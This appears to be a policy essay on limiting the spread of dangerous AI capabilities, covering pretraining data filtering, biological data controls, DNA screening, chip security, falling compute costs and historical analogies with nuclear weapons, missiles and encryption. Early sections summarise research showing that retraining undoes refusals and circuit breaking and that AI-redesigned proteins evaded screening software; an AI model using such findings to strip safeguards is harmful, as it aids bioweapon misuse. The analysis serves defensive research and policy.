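Refusals are easy to undo because the model still has the dangerous knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested keeping that knowledge out of the training data. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) of text. They trained one model on all the text and removed documents related to biological threats before training the others.

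Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched each document for terms from a blocklist. About 92 percent of documents passed immediately.
2. A small language model read the rest and decided which ones to remove.

The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, about 8 percent in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final phase. A milder version used the second stage in the final phase and removed 5 percent of documents there. Filtering used less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

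To measure the effect, the researchers used a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological threats but not itself dangerous. Always choosing the longest answer gave a score of 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so they discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general knowledge.

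The more important test was whether someone could put the knowledge back. The researchers retrained the finished models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance to relearning it, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps. Further training on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a technique that scrambles a model's processing of harmful topics. This resistance is useful for open-weight models because people often retrain them for innocent reasons.

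The retraining took 17 hours on two chips, so the computing power needed would not stop an attacker, but O'Brien and colleagues think the difficulty of getting good data might. The harmless dataset and questions they used had cost more than $200,000 to make, and a dangerous dataset would need rarer expertise. They do not know how much of that effort an attacker could skip.

The weakness of filtering is that a model can use information it never learned if somebody supplies it. The filtered models did well when the researchers gave them a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and a supplied passage together. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage may not need the model much. I find this only partly reassuring, because the best models of 2026 are good at explaining difficult papers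 and planning work based on them.

 

A company that keeps its weights private can make use of the same weakness. It could offer everyone the filtered model and give only vetted scientists a database of the documents that were filtered out.

The experiments also don't show how well filtering works on frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models tested, and a model of that size might infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology in its training data. Distillation could also restore the knowledge if a developer trained a filtered model on an unfiltered model's answers without filtering those answers. Filtering also limits only the models of developers who use it.

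### Restricting biological data and screening DNA

A developer can filter out only the data it recognises as hazardous, and it may not want to filter at all. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes controlling some data at the source. It sorts data into five *biosecurity data levels*, from 0 to 4, with tighter controls at higher levels. More than 100 researchers had already endorsed an appeal about the dangers of AI models trained on biological data.

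The levels depend on what a model could learn from the data. In a conversation with Lawfare, the people who proposed the levels discussed how hard it is to classify data this way instead of by pathogen. A list of dangerous viruses would be simpler to apply, but it would restrict a lot of harmless work on those viruses and miss data on other organisms from which a model could learn a dangerous skill. The concern is data that would help a model predict, for instance, which changes make a virus spread more easily.

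Such data are a promising target for restriction because they are scarce. *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), a commentary on a report by the US National Academies, notes that good, well-organised datasets are rare outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. Finding out what a genetic change does usually takes laboratory work. If only a few laboratories have produced a dataset, a government can ask them to restrict access.

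Data restrictions can do little about data that are already public, and restricting new data could slow urgent research unless the rules allow quick exceptions in an emergency. In early 2020, for example, researchers around the world urgently needed to know how mutations affected the COVID-19 virus's ability to enter cells and escape antibodies.

Screening DNA orders is a safeguard at a later stage, when someone tries to obtain the DNA itself. Researchers often order custom DNA from specialised companies, which can check the sequence against known dangers and find out who the customer is. These checks work equally well whether the customer had help from an American model, a distilled copy or no model at all.

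But AI can make screening harder. Microsoft researchers led by Bruce Wittmann reported in *Science* in October 2025 that AI-redesigned versions of toxic proteins could get past existing screening software. After its makers updated it, the software caught about 97 percent of the versions most likely to work. The speed of the defenders' response is encouraging, but the episode also shows that screening needs constant maintenance. Screening also has to cover nearly all suppliers, because a buyer can avoid the careful ones.

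President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI led to American rules that tied screening to federal research money. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and in May told officials to revise the screening rules.

### The three pillars of Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks and colleagues combine many of these controls into three pillars:

- *Compute security* means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from smugglers. Sellers would need a licence naming the buyer, and owners would report every resale or move. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in the wrong country.
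- *Information security* means protecting model weights and research ideas from hackers and insiders.
- *AI security* means making models hard to misuse, through refusals, filters, identity checks and compulsory government tests of the safeguards. Developers would be partly liable if somebody used their model to cause great harm. Hendrycks and colleagues prefer this to licensing because good practice changes every year and few agencies could keep up.

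They deliberately call for less security in the second pillar than a policy of keeping a lead would require. They want security that can withstand well-resourced terrorists and employees who believe that AI should be free. Security against the most capable states could take years and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up a double-digit percentage of researchers at most American AI companies. They worry less about theft by China than about a public leak, which would reach everyone.

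Even the lower standard takes effort to meet. In her Senate testimony, Toner said that a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messages in 2023. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to leading AI developers.

The first pillar, chip security, has a diplomatic problem. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China will guard its own chips for the same reason that the United States wants Russia to guard its nuclear material. But the system that keeps chips from terrorists would also enforce the export controls that hold China back. The United States would find it easier to get Chinese help with DNA screening or controls on biological data, which have little to do with who leads in AI.

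### The falling cost of a fixed ability

Toner accepts that the danger from terrorists is real and that each pillar may have a use. She objects to the idea of permanently preventing an ability from spreading. She asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Control would become more intrusive and less effective every year. Nuclear technology did not develop this way, but the resources needed for a given AI ability do keep shrinking.

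In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) find that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. At that rate, a score that costs $100 million to reach today would cost about $7.7 million in a year, $600,000 in two years and $45,000 in three.

However, their figure is for *using* a model, and someone without the weights of a suitable model has to train one first. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*). The cost of use matters most once dangerous weights are public. Until then, the cost of training is the better guide to who could get the ability without permission.

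The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls each year, but estimates of how fast vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a study of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, which found that it halved every 8.4 months, or fell 2.7-fold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the researcher Anson Ho guesses tenfold a year, after including later stages of training that older studies left out. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines how much less compute later models needed to match earlier ones between 2023 and 2025, and expects a fall of about 20-fold over the following year.

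| What gets cheaper | Fall per year | $100 million after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | $37 million | $14 million | $5 million |
| Training, Ho's guess | 10-fold | $10 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| Training, MIRI's guess | 20-fold | $5 million | $250,000 | $12,500 |
| Using a model | 13-fold | $7.7 million | $0.6 million | $45,000 |

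The training rows assume that chip prices stay the same, but computing power per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.3 a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability*. Ho's tenfold yearly fall in compute then becomes a 13-fold yearly fall in cost, the same as the figure for using a model. So $45,000 after three years is a reasonable central guess for training too.

This estimate is very uncertain. Ho's 80 percent range runs from twofold to 50-fold a year. With the same adjustment for chips, the cost after three years could be anywhere from $5.7 million to less than $400. Governments would have to worry about well-funded organisations at the high end of that cost range, and about everyone at the low end.

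The compute needed to train a model with a dangerous ability might fall more slowly than these averages suggest. Some of the measured reductions come from distillation, which requires access to a stronger model that already has the ability. In an early example that Ho describes, distillation preserved 97 percent of a model's abilities with 3 percent of the original training compute. If only a vetted group can get dangerous answers from the strongest models, developers outside that group who are behind can't use distillation to copy those answers. But some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

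Efficiency gains may also be larger for large developers. Ho cites experiments in which switching from an older network design to the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 6 at a small scale and 26 at a scale 30 times larger. If that pattern holds, a terrorist group with a small cluster would benefit less from better methods than a big company. The experiments were tiny compared with real training runs, so I would not rely on this.

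The cost of use also falls unevenly. Roodman and Bye find that it drops about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and 4.7-fold a year two years later. This may be because companies charge a premium until competition removes it. Governments should therefore expect the largest drops in cost soon after an ability first appears, when they have had the least time to prepare.

### How much time a control buys

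A control that makes an ability k times as expensive delays its spread to people with a given budget by

ln(k) / ln(r)

years, where r is the factor by which costs fall each year. Making an ability ten times as expensive buys about 11 months if costs fall 13-fold a year, and 28 months if they fall 2.7-fold.

Toner's objection is strong in the faster case. A government that wanted to stop an ability from spreading would have to make it ten times harder to obtain every 11 months. It might start by watching a few large data centres, but it would later have to watch small businesses and eventually home computers. Barnett, who wants much stricter controls than Toner does, agrees that limits on computing power would probably stop being feasible if one consumer chip could train a dangerous model.

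It also shows why a temporary control can be worthwhile. Eleven months is long enough to fix important software or start producing protective equipment, though probably too short to redesign a country's pandemic defences. Toner herself values the current lag between private models and openly available equivalents because it lengthens the adaptation buffer.

Toner's disagreement with Hendrycks and colleagues is narrower than it looks. Their chapter on nonproliferation ends by accepting that the approach is "not a permanent solution" and presenting it as a way to gain time to make society more resilient, although she reads them as wanting to block access indefinitely. They still differ on how much control is justified in the meantime. For example, Toner has little hope that location-tracking chips would stop terrorists, but she thinks they might help verify an agreement between the United States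 and China.

The calculation also counts only the cost of computing. Suppose training a dangerous biological model took $45,000 of compute and a dataset that would cost $5 million to recreate in a laboratory. Even free computing would then reduce the total cost by less than 1 percent. Controls on scarce data and physical materials can therefore last longer than controls on chips. They could still fail suddenly, since one theft or careless publication would release the dataset for good. Automated laboratories might also make new data cheaper. Restricting data and materials is the best answer to Toner's objection that I know of, but it covers only a few capabilities. Hacking, for example, needs no rare materials, and training data for it are plentiful.

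Rivals can also agree to restrict a dangerous capability because they share an interest in doing so, and this works best early on. While training a dangerous model costs $100 million, an agreement between the United States and China would cover most of those able to train one. If the cost fell to $45,000, the agreement would no longer cover most of them, and each government would have to police large numbers of its own citizens. Even in the early period, each developer has an incentive to leave the restraint to others, because it bears the whole loss from holding back a popular model while everyone shares the benefit.

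Barnett and Scher think some technologies, including biological weapons, are much easier to use for attack than to defend against. If so, a society might use the extra months from temporary controls to prepare and still not be ready. The case for such controls is therefore strongest for dangers with a known defence that takes time to put in place.

### Open-weight models and policy in 2026

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest step to reverse. A company can cut off a customer who misuses its model, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Among the ways governments could lose control of AI, Barnett considers losing track of existing chips difficult to reverse and releasing a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse. This favours caution before a release, since a developer that waits too long can still publish later.

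Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international ban on publishing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist. An advantage of this narrow rule is that it would not affect most open-weight models. But governments would have to agree on a test and apply it before each release. They would also have to decide what to do about a model that falls short of the expert on its own but matches one when connected to specialised biological software.

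Barnett would act earlier, by preventing developers from training catastrophically dangerous models. The weights of the best open models take up only about one terabyte, so a developer could never prove to a foreign government that it had deleted every copy. But his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes models that could substantially help to build a dangerous successor, or that somebody could modify into one. That covers much of what frontier developers are trying to build, so his proposal is a limit on general capability, with all the verification problems of such a limit.

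The measures that governments and companies adopted or drafted in 2026 do little to restrict open-weight models. The White House accord does not cover the Chinese companies that now publish the best open-weight models, and China's draft export controls would not apply to a model whose weights were already online.

As a compromise, developers could publish only models trained on filtered data and reserve the missing knowledge for vetted scientists. Filtering would take little computing power and let general capability keep spreading. Chinese companies could keep their open-weight business, and neither country would have to let the other into its data centres, because anyone can test a published model. Determined experts could still restore some of the knowledge, so DNA screening would remain necessary. Before relying on this approach, governments would need to know whether filtering works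 on models hundreds of times larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, and against attackers who have better data.

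## What nuclear weapons, missiles and encryption show about short leads and controls

Before AI, the United States tried to keep atomic bombs, long-range missiles and strong encryption from spreading. The results differed, depending mainly on what a rival needed to copy each technology and whether the countries that already had it wanted the same thing.

### The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American nuclear monopoly lasted from the first atomic test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most forecasters had expected it to last longer. *How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, collects many of their forecasts. The first row below comes from *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), and the last from the CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948).

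| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a rival bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science administrators | September 1944 | Within four years |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | About 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the bomb project | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in secret |
| Arthur Vandenberg, senator | December 1945 | Perhaps 1947 |
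| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | About 1951 |
| CIA | July 1948 | Probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

Groves had access to more secrets than anyone else in the table, and his estimate was the furthest off. He knew, for example, that his organisation controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The shortage hampered the Soviet project, but hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, and it turned out to be fairly plentiful. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says Moscow did not know in August 1945 where its uranium would come from. A year later it had found large deposits in the Soviet zone of Germany. By 1951 the project employed more than 600,000 people, about half of them looking for uranium or mining it. Groves had judged fairly well what the Soviet economy could do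 in normal times, but Stalin was willing to sacrifice almost everything else to the bomb.

AI chips are now a scarce input, as uranium was for nuclear weapons. The monopoly suggests that cornering such an input delays a determined state, but by less than those cornering it expect. Chips should be harder to replace than uranium, though, because a country has to learn how to make advanced chips rather than find a deposit to mine.

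Soviet spies inside the American project shortened the monopoly but were not the main reason it ended. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov thought they had saved one or two years at most, according to Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites an estimate of six months to two years for Klaus Fuchs, the best-known of them. Without the spies, the first Soviet test might have come in 1950 or 1951, about when the physicists expected it. Some of the help was public. In August 1945 the American government published a semi-technical account of how it had built the bomb, and the Soviet secret police printed 30,000 copies in Russian. Distillation may similarly save time for AI developers that are behind but could have caught up without it.

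### Why the Baruch Plan failed

Bush and Conant expected other countries to catch up within four years, and thought America could not monopolise the raw materials. They therefore wanted it to share the science and accept international inspections, and warned that too much secrecy could start an arms race with the Soviet Union. Some people now argue for cooperation on AI for a similar reason, because its capabilities are spreading fast.

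In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an official American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry in every country, and the United States would eventually give up its bombs. Countries that broke the rules would be punished swiftly, and no great power could veto the punishment.

The main difficulty was the order of the steps. The plan began with a survey of Soviet resources and left the destruction of American bombs until the end, so the United States could have learned what it wanted and then abandoned the plan. Under the Soviet counterproposal, the United States would first destroy its bombs, within three months, and each country would punish violations under its own laws.

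At the end of December, the UN's Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union could still block them in the Security Council, so the vote had no effect. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, his delegate Andrei Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given it up. In Washington, many officials thought the American monopoly would last for years and give them leverage. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better diplomacy could have saved the plan, partly because any inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would have looked to Stalin like a mortal threat.

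An AI agreement would face the same problem if, for example, China had to declare all its chips while American companies went on training. This counts against Anthropic's expectation that talks will go best when America is far ahead. The United States has never been further ahead in nuclear weapons than in 1946, when it got no agreement. Its main nuclear agreements with the Soviet Union came in 1963 (a partial test ban), 1968 (nonproliferation) and 1972 (limits on missiles), when the Soviets had a large arsenal.

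Losing the lead did not make the United States cooperate straight away either. It responded to the Soviet test by developing the hydrogen bomb, which it tested in 1952. The number of nuclear warheads rose from more than 100 in 1949 to more than 10,000 in 1959. The two countries raced for fourteen years after the Soviet test before the first test-ban treaty. This is only one case, and they were also quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran.

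### What the monopoly was worth

Several American generals, including Curtis LeMay, wanted to keep the monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union before it had the bomb, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, wanted America to threaten war. President Truman's government decided against using force because the public was tired of war, most of the army had gone home, and planners did not know where to find many of the targets. The United States also had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have answered an attack by overrunning western Europe.

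Overconfidence may also have helped keep the peace. Officials who expected the monopoly to last well into the 1950s saw no need to hurry. Zaidi and Dafoe think a strike would have become a realistic option if Washington had been more alarmed about the Soviet programme and had known where its sites were. In AI, good information about a rival could make an agreement easier to verify, but the leader would also know when its lead was about to end and what to attack.

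America's nuclear monopoly gave it little power over Soviet behaviour. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the monopoly still held. In May 1949 a military committee reported that an atomic attack on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union, as Holloway recounts. The monopoly probably helped America most by letting it bring its troops home and still deter an invasion of western Europe, though nobody knows whether Stalin would have invaded otherwise.

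This is some evidence that being the only one to have a powerful technology, even for four years, is not decisive. But there are two reasons not to apply it directly to AI. First, the United States could not use its lead fully because each bomb needed material that took months to produce, whereas an AI company can run a new model on all its chips the day it finishes training. Second, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, more nuclear weapons add little once a country can retaliate after any attack. A follower with a few hundred secure warheads doesn't need to match a leader with thousands, but there is no obvious point at which a follower in AI could stop worrying about the gap.

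### Racing each other while keeping others out

While the superpowers raced each other, they cooperated to keep nuclear weapons from everyone else. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) explains this as a combination of a cartel and a bargain. Some states will give up nuclear weapons only under pressure, and both superpowers have to apply it, since a state pressured by one could otherwise turn to the other for protection. Pressure takes a lot of resources, so the superpowers can keep it up only if most states comply willingly, and those states need something in return.

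Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, they got the right to nuclear energy and help in developing it, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons.

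In 1977, for example, the cartel stopped a nuclear test in South Africa. A Soviet satellite spotted the preparations, Moscow told Washington, and both put pressure on South Africa to call off the test. The country still went on to build six bombs in secret, then dismantled them around 1990.

| States that | Number |
|---|---|
| Seriously considered or sought nuclear weapons, by common counts | About 30 |
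| Built them | 10 |
| Built them and gave them up (South Africa) | 1 |
| Gave up weapons inherited from the Soviet Union (Belarus, Kazakhstan, Ukraine) | 3 |
| Have them today | 9 |

Six of the ten countries that have built nuclear weapons, counting Israel, had done so by 1968, and only four more have in the almost six decades since. Some of the slowdown would probably have happened without the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because many countries never wanted a bomb or relied on an ally that had one. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the nonproliferation regime substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, but earlier studies did not find this.

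The leaders' shared interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons decided this case, though it helped that reactors and enrichment plants are large and hard to hide. This supports the view of Hendrycks and colleagues that great powers can compete with each other while keeping a dangerous technology from terrorists and small states. The United States and China share some of this interest in AI, and the biggest data centres are just as visible. But Toner's objection about falling costs applies to AI and not to bombs, which still take kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium. AI also has no equivalent of the nuclear cartel, since Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models, whereas neither superpower let its companies share bomb designs freely.

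The bargain depended on separating peaceful from military uses, which proved difficult. The scientists whose report Baruch adapted had hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope, so that nobody could easily make a bomb from it. Critics, including Groves, soon called this impractical, and it never worked well enough. The closest equivalent in AI is training an open-weight model without hazardous data, which is also unproven at full scale.

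### Missile controls and the time they bought

The Missile Technology Control Regime began in 1987, when the United States, Canada, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom agreed to restrict exports of nuclear-capable missiles and the technology for making them. Its rules are voluntary, not set by treaty, and each government applies them through its own export laws. The strictest rules cover missiles that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Membership grew to 32 in just over a decade and has since reached 35, according to the Arms Control Association's *Revitalizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*. China is not a member.

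The regime's supporters credit it with helping to end several programmes. Argentina, Egypt and Iraq abandoned their joint Condor II missile, and Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan shelved or cancelled projects, as the Foreign Policy Association notes. How much the controls contributed is disputed. An article published by the Arms Control Association calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst" and describes the embargo as only a contributing factor, even in the strongest examples. A report prepared for America's top military officer found that the regime had not achieved its core purpose, according to the Hudson Institute's *Modernizing the Missile Technology Control Regime*.

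North Korea and Iran are the clearest failures of missile controls, and they show how a single supplier outside the control regime can undermine much of what the suppliers inside it achieve. Iran's Khorramshahr missile probably derives from a North Korean missile with Soviet origins, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges*.

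The best argument for the regime, made in the Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, is that it slowed even the surviving programmes enough for neighbouring countries to adjust. By this standard, a control can succeed by providing an adaptation buffer, even if it stops no one for good.

Missile controls could slow programmes because buyers needed parts, materials and expertise from a few suppliers. The supply of advanced AI chips is even more concentrated, since only a few companies can make them or the machines that produce them. But anyone who has a copy of a model's weights can supply everyone else. China is the most important supplier of open weights, so it would have to be part of any similar regime for AI models.

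### How encryption escaped its controls

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments had a near-monopoly on it until the 1970s, when researchers at IBM and several universities published strong methods. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried and failed to get legal control over this research. An NSA employee once warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The researchers took legal advice and gave the talk, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

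The government could still control sales, as Diffie and Landau (2005) describe in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Their account is detailed, though they were not neutral, since Diffie had co-invented public-key cryptography and both worked for a computer company. American law classed encryption as a munition, so a company needed a separate licence for each foreign customer, and getting one could take months. In 1992 the government agreed to approve products quickly if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

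Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. In 1992 a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month, so trying every 56-bit key would have taken it about 5,500 years. But a fixed limit on key length becomes outdated as computers improve. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, broke a 56-bit key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. Two months later the government relaxed the rules for exporting 56-bit products, but by then customers wanted 128-bit keys.

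Strong encryption had meanwhile spread without the government's permission. The programmer Philip Zimmermann wrote an email program called PGP, with keys far longer than the export rules allowed, and it soon circulated abroad. A grand jury investigated for more than a year and then dropped the case. MIT Press printed the program's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read, and the government did not challenge the book's protection as free speech. Another programmer, Daniel Bernstein, won two court rulings that he could publish encryption code online, although new regulations ended the case before the Supreme Court could hear it. Open-source software made enforcement harder still, because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system exported without it.

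The government gave up most of the controls in 2000. By then, online commerce needed strong encryption, and Congress was close to forcing a change. European governments had learned of an American-led network that intercepted satellite communications, and wanted protection from it. The US armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software that was secure enough to use.

Diffie and Landau explain how the export controls harmed American companies and users, though they don't estimate the total cost. American computer companies made more than half their sales abroad, and producing two versions of everything was expensive. Many therefore sold the weaker version at home too, which left Americans less secure. The controls also gave foreign competitors an opportunity. Some of the damage outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old, weak export-grade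 keys, and that an attacker could trick browsers into using them.

Diffie and Landau judge that controls on encryption succeeded for forty of their fifty years, because few people outside government wanted encryption before the internet. The controls failed once encryption was both easy to copy and in great commercial demand. Open-weight models have had both features from the start.

AI is somewhat easier to control than encryption was, because any home computer could run PGP, whereas the best AI models need expensive chips, at least until equally capable models can run on cheaper hardware. The case for abandoning controls is also weaker for AI. The National Academies concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, since it mostly protects people. That is much less clear for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, so a government might reasonably accept greater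 drawbacks to delay its spread.

### Whether advanced technology has become harder to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that advanced weapons have become so complex that copying them no longer saves much time or money. This contradicts the view of many scholars of international relations that followers have an advantage because they can copy what the leader spent years developing. Copying was easier before the First World War, when Germany managed to build battleships comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought*. More recently, America's F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005, and China's J-20 followed in 2017, despite years of Chinese espionage.

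One reason is the precision required. Gilli and Gilli explain in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that a single-engine fighter cannot have even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure. Another reason is tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers acquire through practice and can't fully write down. In War on the Rocks, Gilli and Gilli quote former US defence secretary Ashton Carter and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen."

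Training a frontier AI model also takes tacit knowledge, such as which data to use and how to rescue a failing training run. But the finished model, unlike a jet engine, is a file that can be copied, and the copy works as well as the original even if its new owner doesn't know how to train one. Distillation doesn't even require the file. The lag of four to nine months in AI, compared with twelve years for stealth fighters, suggests that the argument does not hold for models.

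The argument holds much better for chips. Making the most advanced ones requires extreme precision, specialised suppliers and decades of experience, and stolen blueprints replace only part of that. This is the best historical reason to think that chip controls could last longer than Groves's control of uranium. The argument may also apply to weapons that use AI, since a country still has to build the aircraft and make all the parts work together. A country could therefore match its rival's models within months but remain years behind in what its armed forces can do with them.

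Software, however, is not always easy to copy. Gilli and Gilli name aerospace software as one of the fields in which China lagged. A fighter's software stays inside the fighter, and a rival can't send it millions of questions. AI models are easy to imitate partly because companies sell their answers to almost anyone who pays. A company that kept its best model to itself would be harder to copy, but it would give up the revenue from selling it, and everyone else would go without the model's benefits.

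## Preparing society before a dangerous capability spreads

Even if a dangerous AI capability is going to spread, governments and companies can prepare for it. A hospital with offline backups can recover from a cyberattack that might have closed it without them, whichever model the attackers used. But the preparations have to be ready in time. Toner calls the time available the "adaptation buffer", which starts when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon have the capability and ends when the capability is widely available.

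### The timing condition

The buffer has two parts. The warning time, W, runs from the clear forecast to the day the first model has the ability. The lag, L, runs from that day until the ability is widely available. A defence that takes time D to put in place will be ready if

W + L > D

If experts foresee a capability six months before any model has it, and openly available models match it seven months after the first model does, defenders have 13 months to prepare. A seven-month lag is plausible because open models trail by four to six months on public benchmarks and by eight to ten on private ones.

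| Defence | Time it takes | Result with a 13-month buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Installing a software fix | 43 days | More than 11 months to spare |
| Replacing network devices that are already out of support | 12 months | 1 month to spare |
| Replacing the other ageing network devices | 18 months | 5 months late |
| Replacing industrial control systems | 10 to 15 years | 9 to 14 years late |

The 43 days is the median time organisations took to fully install a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Cloud software can be fixed faster, because the provider updates it for every customer at once. But organisations had fully fixed only 26 percent of the flaws on a US government list of flaws that attackers already exploit. The median presumably leaves out flaws that nobody fixed, and a longer buffer would not help with those.

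The next two rows are deadlines set by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to Help Net Security's *CISA orders US federal agencies to replace unsupported edge devices*. They cover routers, firewalls and similar equipment that sits between an organisation's network and the internet and no longer gets fixes from its manufacturer. Agencies have three months just to list what they own, and the work could take longer than the deadlines allow.

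Industrial control systems run power stations, waterworks and factories. Their components last 10 to 15 years, according to the security guide from the American standards agency NIST, compared with three to five for office computers. Operators could replace the components sooner in an emergency, but not all of them within 13 months, so they would need a much quicker stopgap, such as disconnecting the controllers from the internet.

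Lengthening W or L, or shortening D, can meet the condition. To lengthen W and L, Toner suggests limited restrictions, which can delay the spread of an ability, and better forecasts, which can give earlier warning. For example, AI companies run *uplift trials*, which compare how well people do a dangerous task, or a harmless substitute for it, with and without a model's help.

Forecasting from past trends can fail badly. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) calculate in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* that, at the 1994 to 2016 rate of progress, predictions of the most complex protein structures would not have matched the accuracy of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold until the 2070s. AlphaFold reached that accuracy within a few years, so a forecast based on the trend in 2016 would have given no useful warning.

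For help with making known pathogens, Toner thought the buffer had already begun. She cited OpenAI's February 2025 statement that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices do this. A 13-month buffer, including six months of warning, would have ended in March 2026. The real date is uncertain, partly because developers cannot tell exactly how much their models help. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

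### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

A defence can work at several points between a capability's spread and a disaster. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe a chain of events in which somebody develops a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the rest:

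- *Avoidance* makes dangerous use harder or less attractive, for example by denying people the materials they need or by punishing them.
- *Defence* makes an attempt less likely to succeed.
- *Remedy* limits the damage when an attempt does succeed.

A terrorist group might use AI to attack a power grid. Police in different countries can cooperate to find and prosecute the group's members. The electricity company can use AI to find and fix flaws in its software. If the power still goes out, hospitals can run on generators while engineers follow a restart plan they have practised.

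No layer has to be very good by itself. If avoidance prevents half of the attempts, defence stops 80 percent of the remainder, and remedies halve the damage from those that succeed, the expected damage falls to 5 percent of what it would have been (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5). This assumes the layers fail independently, but a power cut that also disables the emergency phone network would defeat two layers at once. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because airline staff could not get to work.

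Bernardi and colleagues define *resilience* as the capacity to keep adapting, which means identifying new risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. A country with good defences against this year's models would therefore not be resilient if it needed years to organise the next set.

### Cyber defences at the end of 2026

| Defence | Who must act | Cost | Progress |
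|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing flaws | Software makers | About $150 a task in a 2025 contest | AI tools work, but unread reports are piling up |
| Installing the fixes | Everyone who runs the software | Staff time and interruptions | Slower than a year earlier |
| Replacing unsupported devices | Their owners | New equipment | Compulsory only for US federal civilian agencies |
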